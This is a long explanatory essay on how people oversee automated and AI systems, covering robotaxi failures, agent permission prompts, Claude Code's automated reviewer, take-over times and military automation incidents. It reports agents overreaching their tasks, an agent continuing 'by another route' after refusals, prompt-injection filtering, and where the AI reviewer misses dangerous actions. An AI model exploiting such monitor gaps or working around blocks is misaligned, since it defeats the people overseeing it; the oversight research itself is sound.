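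The San Francisco blackout showed that cars that stop in the wrong place can obstruct emergency crews. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People trying to report the problem had to queue as well. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency management department, who said her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

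Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision. A degraded system may likewise take its safe default action because of a false reading.

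Designers can make defaults depend on location, so that a car waits before an intersection and never inside it. They also need to consider what happens if every vehicle uses the default at once. One robotaxi that waits 30 seconds at an intersection causes hardly any harm, but several hundred that wait for many minutes can block the streets that ambulances, tow trucks and the other robotaxis need.

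### When an AI agent should ask

A software agent can usually stop without blocking a street, so a default of waiting costs less. But one person may have several agents running and receive questions from all of them. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol that has an agent contact a person in three situations:

- its confidence in the next step falls below a set threshold;
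- the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database or transferring money;
- it is going round in circles or has used up its allotted steps.

The protocol also specifies how much of the agent's work each type of message stops. A request for permission halts the agent completely, a question pauses only the current thread of work, and a notification lets the agent continue. Liang and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on one simulated server repair, which is little evidence of how people would cope with it. The confidence rule fails when the agent has high confidence in a wrong reading, because it will not ask. The rule about irreversible actions does not depend on the agent's confidence, but somebody has to list those actions beforehand.

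These rules look at one agent at a time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Suppose a manager has delegated some purchases, and one agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old orders, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the answer and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

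$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point another search is no longer worth doing, and the agent should ask.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first, which helps everyone else in the queue. A driverless car could in principle also withdraw its question if the answer given to another car made it unnecessary.

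They also proved that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer next, because the right choice depends on what else is waiting. Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method can reduce delay, but because the model assumes the person's answers are always correct, it can't show whether people decide better when they get fewer questions.

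### Automated review in place of prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. Some users turn the prompts off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting. In March 2026, Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the actions.

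Most actions never reach this reviewer. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to check and reverse. The reviewer judges the rest, including shell commands and contact with outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the material seems to contain hidden instructions.

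The review has two stages. A quick check, tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, which the company treats as benign. A slower check then reconsiders only the stopped actions, which cut the share of benign actions blocked to 0.4%. The slower check also let more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full process missed 5.7%.

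In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook the user's request for a task as consent to a particular action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, but the reviewer may assume they have.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The default is to refuse the action but let work continue, so a wrong block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns the decision to the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something the user would not want, so it is reasonable to have a person decide at that point.

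Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. The company does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. How much the 17% matters therefore depends on how carefully people would otherwise check.

### Three permission systems compared

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the main options. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond them. For example, the assistant might buy a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for, or read private messages.

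One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission system | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
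|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| AI review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving every action and 14.5 points lower than with AI review, though the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

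The rules mostly postponed the decisions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of those. The people who saw every action approved 40% of the same seven actions. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates were still 61% and 32%.

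Yan's study does not establish why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the worst cases. Yan treats the comparison as only suggestive, because the rule-writers saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask" and all late recruits went into the rules group.

The result for AI review perhaps matters more to the argument about attention. The reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three necessary ones, so 7 of their 10 prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 7 of 18 for people asked to approve every action. Fewer and better-chosen prompts did not make people more careful, since they approved 46% of the overreach actions. An 18-action session lasting a few minutes may be too short to tire anyone, so the benefit of fewer prompts could still appear over weeks of use.

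The same numbers support a safe default. If the system had refused everything the reviewer was unsure about, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. That would probably be a good trade for a lounge pass, but the user might miss a flight if the system refused an airport taxi.

### What the operator stops learning

The main objection to making fewer requests is that the operator learns something from each one. A person who confirms dark signals all afternoon knows that the power is out, and a developer who approves each command has at least a rough idea of what the agent is doing. A system that handles everything until it can't leaves the hardest decision to someone who has not been following. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, and the crew of Air France 447 were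 in much the same position when the autopilot disconnected.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among people who use coding agents, through interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Practitioners understood the agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened behind the scenes. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. In auto mode, the agent has instructions to look for another way after a block, but not to work around the block itself. A user who never sees the block is even less likely to notice if the agent does work around it.

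Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well. The experiment concerns the use of agents in general, so it does not show that permission prompts would have helped. Someone who approves 93% of prompts, perhaps without reading many of them, may not learn much from them either.

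Designers can answer part of the objection by separating notifications from requests. The operator can learn that the power is out from one message that needs no reply, and a developer can read a list of blocked actions at the end of a session. Similarly, an Airbus display shows the crew that it is holding messages back. But people have little reason to read a message that requires no action, so what the operator knows depends on whether they check the log before they need it.

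## Whether people can use the information in the time they have

An operator who has not been following a system has to catch up when its message arrives, and the time budget is already running. They must notice the message, understand it, decide and act. If $B$ is the time budget, the answer arrives in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le B$$

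The steps overlap in practice, since a person may reach for a control while still reading, but the sum is a reasonable first estimate. Designers who want to show more information hope it will improve the decision, but it usually increases the second term.

### What a longer message costs

The first of the inspection drone's three messages gives the drone's state and its request in 18 words. The reasons add 26 words and the expected outcome another 35. At four words a second, a typical speed for silent reading, the operator needs 4.5 seconds to read the first message and about 20 seconds to read all three.

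Suppose the drone will reach a forest in 25 seconds, and the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the message, 5 to decide and 2 to act. That leaves 15 seconds to understand the situation. The short message leaves about 10 of those seconds for looking at the camera picture. The full message takes 5 seconds too long, even if the operator looks at nothing else. A message that gives the state and outcome without the reasons takes about 13 seconds, which just fits.

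Extra information seems to speed up decisions when it replaces work operators would have done anyway, and to slow them down when it gives operators something new to read and connect. In the vehicle-choice experiments, people decided faster with the high-transparency display, probably because it showed comparisons they would otherwise have had to work out. In the agent-approval study, decisions took more than twice as long with the full log as with the plain prompt.

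The value of those seconds also depends on the safe default. Let $F$ be the share of requests that the operator answers in time, $a$ the chance that an answer is right, and $d$ the chance that the default is right when no answer comes. Then

$$P(\text{right outcome}) = Fa + (1-F)d$$

In an invented example, operators answer 95% of short messages in time and get 80% of those answers right. They answer 80% of full messages in time and get 90% of those right. If the default action, taken when no answer arrives in time, is always wrong, the short message is better, with 76% right outcomes compared with 72%. If the default is right half the time, the full message is better, with 82% compared with about 79%. The two are equal when the default is right about 27% of the time. A good safe default therefore strengthens the case for a longer message, and a designer who wants to show more has a reason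 to improve the default first.

### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether a better display can compensate for having less time to decide. Participants in a similar vehicle-choice task had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice from an automated aid, and saw either more or less of the aid's reasoning.

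With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the aid's mistakes and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency made people more accurate, and they rated the aid as more trustworthy and easier to use. But greater transparency did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

Some invented numbers illustrate this pattern. Suppose people with the plainer display are right 80% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 74% when they have 12, while people with the fuller display are right 85% and 79% of the time. The fuller display adds five points at either speed, so a designer should not remove it merely because time is short. But cutting the time lowers accuracy by six points with either display. If transparency protected people from time pressure, they would lose fewer points with the fuller display.

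The evidence for no protective effect is weaker than the evidence for the other two results. If each of the four averages has a standard error of $s$ and the errors are independent, the overall effect of transparency also has a standard error of $s$, but the difference between the two losses has a standard error of $2s$. An experiment therefore needs about four times as much data to detect a protective effect as to detect an overall effect of the same size, so a small protective effect could have gone unnoticed.

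The result suggests that giving people more information and giving them more time are separate ways for a design to help. If a system can predict when it will reach the limit of its abilities, an earlier request is likely to help in a way that adding information to a late request cannot. The result also suggests that 12 seconds was still long enough for people to benefit from the fuller display in this task. There must be some shorter limit at which they would not benefit, but two time limits are too few to locate it.

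Telling people to be careful does not seem to make up for a lack of time. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which used a similar task, when their trust in the aid was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make them more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency.

Some decisions allow less than 12 seconds. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* had participants act as drone operators and decide, in either 15 or 4 seconds, whether to launch an attack. They weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to allies, civilians and infrastructure, with or without advice from an AI. The researchers hypothesised that people with less time would rely too heavily on the AI. If so, including the system's own recommendation in a request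 would influence operators more when they have less time to check it.

### How quickly drivers take over

Research on automated driving has far more data on how quickly people respond. The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), collected 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each time ran from a request to take over, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

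Most of the studies compared at least two conditions, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate what each change did to the average time.

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
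| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Each effect marked with an asterisk comes from five or fewer studies. The last row concerns the first term of the sum, since a person looking at a phone may not see a lamp come on. A designer can probably cut more than a second from that term without removing anything from the message.

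In the first row, people took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The longest average in the meta-analysis, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Take-over time therefore depends partly on how fast drivers can act and partly on how much they feel they need to hurry. The drivers who took 3 seconds could perhaps have acted in one, but the extra time seems to have helped, since reviews generally find that take-overs are better when drivers have more time.

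A fast take-over isn't evidence that the driver understands the situation, because the measured time ends with the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. On Air France 447, the pilot flying took the stick within seconds and pulled it the wrong way. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the meta-analysis's researchers, stresses that the meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that drivers get their hands and feet into position about equally fast in different situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Working out what is happening on the road does not speed up in the same way.

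Average take-over times also understate how long slower drivers need. In one experiment in the review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Take-over times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If these followed a log-normal curve, which has that shape, a time limit equal to the average would be too short for about four in ten of these drivers. One in twenty would need more than about 8 seconds, and one in a hundred would need more than 10, the minimum time that UN Regulation 157 normally requires the car to wait before it starts to stop itself.

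Liang, Calvert and van Lint therefore propose that a car should predict how long its driver will take and add a buffer:

$$B = \hat{T} + b$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the predicted take-over time and $b$ the buffer. For the drivers in the example, a buffer of about 3.5 seconds above the average would cover 95% of them, and 6 seconds would cover 99%. Both figures include only the time to a driver's first deliberate input, not the time to complete the manoeuvre. According to the review, outcomes improve as the time budget rises above what a driver needs, then get worse if it becomes much too long, partly because a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review describes the general shape of this relationship but not where the peak lies.

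Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real take-overs reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers watching the road, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would respond. Drivers also usually need to look at the road, not read a paragraph. An average of 2.72 seconds is much too low to use in planning for an authorisation request that the operator has to read and weigh.

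### Letting the pilot choose the moment

An operator can notice and understand some of what is happening before a transfer begins. This may explain a result from Vogl and colleagues, who tested Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks. When the aviators decided when to hand a task to the automation, they kept a much better understanding of the situation across the change than when the software took over without their approval. They were also better at judging when to rely on the automation, and spent less time checking a task it was already doing. Forced transfers with the more transparent display gave the worst results overall.

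Vogl and colleagues varied how the automation took over a task, but a degraded system usually needs to hand one back, and it often can't wait for a convenient moment. It can still warn the operator early that a request is likely. For example, the drone could give a warning when it first detects fog ahead, so that the operator can look at the map before having to make a decision. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second faster. Early warning could improve understanding more than speed, but average take-over times don't measure understanding.

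### The altitude reading on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct what data its systems had and when.

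The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The ship's identification equipment briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment's search area did not follow a moving target unless an operator moved it by hand. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. It did not answer their radio warnings and kept flying towards the ship.

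In the final moments, an operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although it climbed throughout and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The captain and his senior officers worked from four screens, each 42 inches square, which could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Individual consoles showed the altitude in a small text readout, as one of about ten items.

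According to the inquiry, the readout gave the altitude as a plain number. To tell from such a number that an aircraft is climbing, a person has to read it, remember it and read it again some seconds later. The same readout showed the range, which fell as the aircraft approached. The investigators thought the operator might have confused the two numbers, or might have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

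Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire, but the captain heard of a possible threat only about four minutes before he decided, and he was also directing the fight with the boats. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. When information passes through several people, each needs time to notice and understand it, which leaves less time for the last person to act on it.

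The display was only part of the problem. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the altitude on the console in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it increasing, but the adviser trusted the reports instead. Medical experts who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects or misreads information that doesn't fit. Someone that certain might misread a large display too. The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive.

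The inquiry recommended that the Navy reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude directly. Crowe agreed and suggested a simple indication of "ascending" or "descending". He also wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest, so commanders would not have to shift attention back and forth between displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices.

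This was the US military's inquiry into its own conduct, and it cleared the captain of blame. Its account of the altitude is still fairly reliable, because evidence from another ship, the USS Sides, matched the recordings. Crowe's suggestion is the most useful part for message design. A single word, "climbing" or "descending", would have replaced two readings and a subtraction, giving the captain more of what he needed in less time.

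### When experts decide well at speed

Experienced people often make good decisions in less time than these sums allow. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at fires. The commanders said they had rarely compared options. They recognised the fire as a kind they had met before, thought of a suitable action, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if they saw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It combines understanding and deciding, which the sums treat separately, into one quick step. Such an expert may need only a few cues from a notification, and a full explanation could slow them down.

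Interviews are imperfect evidence, because people remember their successes and tidy up their reasoning afterwards. In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for believing an expert's quick judgement. The situation must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback on whether they were right.

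When autonomy is degraded, operators often lack both the experience and the reliable cues they need to recognise the problem. Serious failures are rare, so few operators see enough of them to learn the pattern. The cues can also be misleading, because the fault may affect the instruments that the expert has learned to read. On the 737 MAX, the familiar signs of a runaway stabiliser appeared alongside a stall warning and disagreeing airspeeds. To the crew of the Vincennes, an aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings looked like an attack, and the one cue that might have made them doubt this was in the small readout.

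Some degraded states meet the conditions. A remote agent who deals with blocked lanes all day, and sees afterwards whether each car got through, could become fast and accurate at handling them. Simulators can provide practice in rarer failures if the displays behave as they would in a real one. In the take-over studies, a single earlier attempt made people a second faster on average. This shows how quickly familiarity helps, but most of the participants were ordinary drivers meeting the same kind of event again, and such practice does not make them experts in a failure they have not seen.

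### The experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varies the message, the time available and the operator's experience together while including some requests that the operator should refuse. An experiment that did could settle much of the dispute. It would use a simulated vehicle or drone that sometimes loses a sensor and then requests permission to continue. Half the participants would be working operators and half novices, and all would have a second task to do at the same time.

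Each participant would see three kinds of message: the bare request, the request with its main consequence, and the request with the consequence and full reasons. They would have 4, 12, 25 or 60 seconds to answer. In some trials the request would be based on a false reading that a careful operator could detect. If no answer came in time, the simulator would carry out a safe default. The researchers would score the final outcome, because even an excellent answer is useless if it arrives too late. After some trials they would stop the simulation and ask what had changed and what would happen next, to tell whether participants had understood the request or guessed well.

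The main result would be a curve for each message showing how often outcomes were good at each time budget. If the fuller message gives better outcomes even at 4 seconds, those who favour showing more are right, and lack of time is a weaker objection than it seems. If the curves cross, a designer can read from the crossing point how many seconds an operator must have before the reasons are worth including. The curves would probably cross at a shorter time for experts than for novices when the experts had practised the failure, but perhaps not when the failure was new to them.

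## Whether people keep checking, or come to approve by habit

An operator who has time to check a request may still not do so. If the inspection drone has asked for permission 99 times and every request was sound, the operator has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. Checking less can be sensible, since the operator may have other messages to read. It becomes over-reliance when the operator checks less than the system's accuracy warrants. This is likely when a system is degraded, because its accuracy has dropped and the operator's habits formed before the drop.

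### How checking lapses

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on two of these lapses in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means checking the automation too rarely. It arises when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Because the automation seldom fails, neglecting it usually does no harm, so they check it a little less the next time. For example, if a drone's position drifts without setting off an alert, a complacent operator who is busy with a second drone can miss the drift because they don't look at the map.

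Automation bias means following the automation's advice when it is wrong. The operator might open the map, see that the drone is not at its reported position, and still approve the recommended landing. Parasuraman and Manzey think attention contributes to this too, because people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Experts are prone to both automation bias and complacency, and practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

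In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which wrong advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. An authorisation request usually contains advice, so automation bias is the more direct danger, but a complacent operator will look only at the request.

Habituation is simpler. People respond less and less to a message that keeps appearing without consequence, until they answer without reading it. To stop a bad request, an operator has to read it, check it against something else, and act on what they find. The share of bad requests they catch is therefore

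$$c = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{check} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{read and check})$$

If half of operators read the request, half of those check it, and 55% of those who check refuse it, operators catch about 14% of bad requests. They could also catch 14% if everyone read and checked the request but hardly anyone recognised the danger. A more noticeable message would help only in the first case.

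### More automation and worse failures

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. The researchers counted a design as more automated if it did more of these things or did one of them more fully. They then ranked the designs in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

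While the automation worked, people did better with more of it (average tau 0.51). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation did worse (tau −0.34). Excluding ties, the more automated design did better in about three-quarters of comparisons during normal running and worse in about two-thirds after a breakdown. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

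The harm seemed most likely where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. An authorisation request comes just after that point, because the system has already chosen an action and the operator only accepts or refuses it. The icing experiment with status and command displays also supports this, because wrong commands did more damage than wrong descriptions.

In the pooled experiments, however, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, which is hard to overlook. An operator who gets a mistaken request from a system that seems to be working has no such signal and might do worse. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly. They doubt that anyone can use such experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, and they would prefer to base design principles on observing complex work.

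### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

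Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which limited the crew's picture of the airspace. The ministry's investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

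On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles during the war. If the computer had mistaken only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. A crew trained mainly on real threats would expect almost no false reports.

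The Tornado shooting seems closest to automation bias, although the crew did run the main check they had, and the lack of a reply appeared to confirm the computer's classification. Habituation does not explain it, because the crew read the display and acted on it. They had also learned to trust the system during training, before they had seen how it behaved over Iraq. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they also had information besides the computer's classification and some practice at disbelieving it.

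### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people check an AI agent's requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace permission prompts with automated review for most of its subscribers.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

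The software reviewer blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also hard for people to recognise.

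Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The published figures also don't include the number of testers in the late group.

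Even if habit caused the whole decline, the decline accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17% of the commands, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have approved the other 874. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, and others may not have cared what happened to a test environment. People working on their own projects have more to lose, but they don't have an evaluator to impress, so the study could overstate or understate how often they would miss such commands.

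Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The reviewer missed 11% of the commands here, compared with 17% in the company's earlier test on real cases, so the planted commands may have been easier than real ones, or the company may have improved the reviewer. These limits seem unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but they leave more doubt about how much of the gap comes from habit.

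Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may only reflect which mode careful users preferred.

### What people do with ordinary prompts

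In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and refuse 3%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but the figure alone does not establish that. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that deserve a refusal, $c$ the share of those that the user refuses, and $f$ the share of sound requests the user refuses by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \pi c + (1-\pi) f$$

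A high approval rate is compatible with careful reading, and a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better. If one request in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer refuses only 0.1% of requests, while someone who refuses 3% at random has a refusal rate thirty times higher.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned on the setting that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. These users have chosen not to check at least some actions. This may be worse than approving by habit, because someone who approves by habit can still stop when a request looks odd.

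People differ in how carefully they say they check permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

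In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people did this, a clearly dangerous command should be among the easiest to catch, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved one. The survey's respondents were a different group and may be more careful, but people also seem to be poor judges of their own vigilance. Participants in Yan's study of three permission systems felt highly in control with all of them, including the one with which they blocked the least.

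Salerno and colleagues conclude that users may repeatedly approve requests because of fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns from its user's past decisions and treats these approvals as a preference could therefore learn to allow things the user never meant to allow.

Some prompts give even a careful reader too little information to judge the request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports in which AI agents had misused files or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

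These counts suggest that closer attention from users would not have prevented all the harm. They do not show how often prompts fail, because a user who reads a prompt and refuses it has nothing to report.

### Asking about plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, and it describes something the user has an opinion on. Users also see fewer plans than permission prompts, so they have less chance to start approving them by habit.

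But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% is evidence of engagement, not of catching danger. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. The agent in the invoice example could have had a good plan until it read the hidden instructions. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished work. A check partway through can stop an early mistake from spreading to later steps. But that result is about what people prefer, and they might stop reading the intermediate checks as well.

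Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end. Their filesystem, YoloFS, sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, so the user judges the changes themselves rather than a command whose effects are uncertain. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's review. These results leave open whether a tired user would find the harm in a long list of changes.

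This works only for actions that someone can undo. The filesystem still requires the user's approval before the agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a password can't be undone. A drone's collision with a power line can't be undone either. For a system like a drone, the nearest equivalent of a plan is an agreement before take-off about what it may do if, for example, it loses positioning over a forest.

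### Deciding before the system suggests an answer

A person who commits to a judgement beforehand can compare the system's request with it. They can set a rule for future cases or judge each case before seeing the advice.

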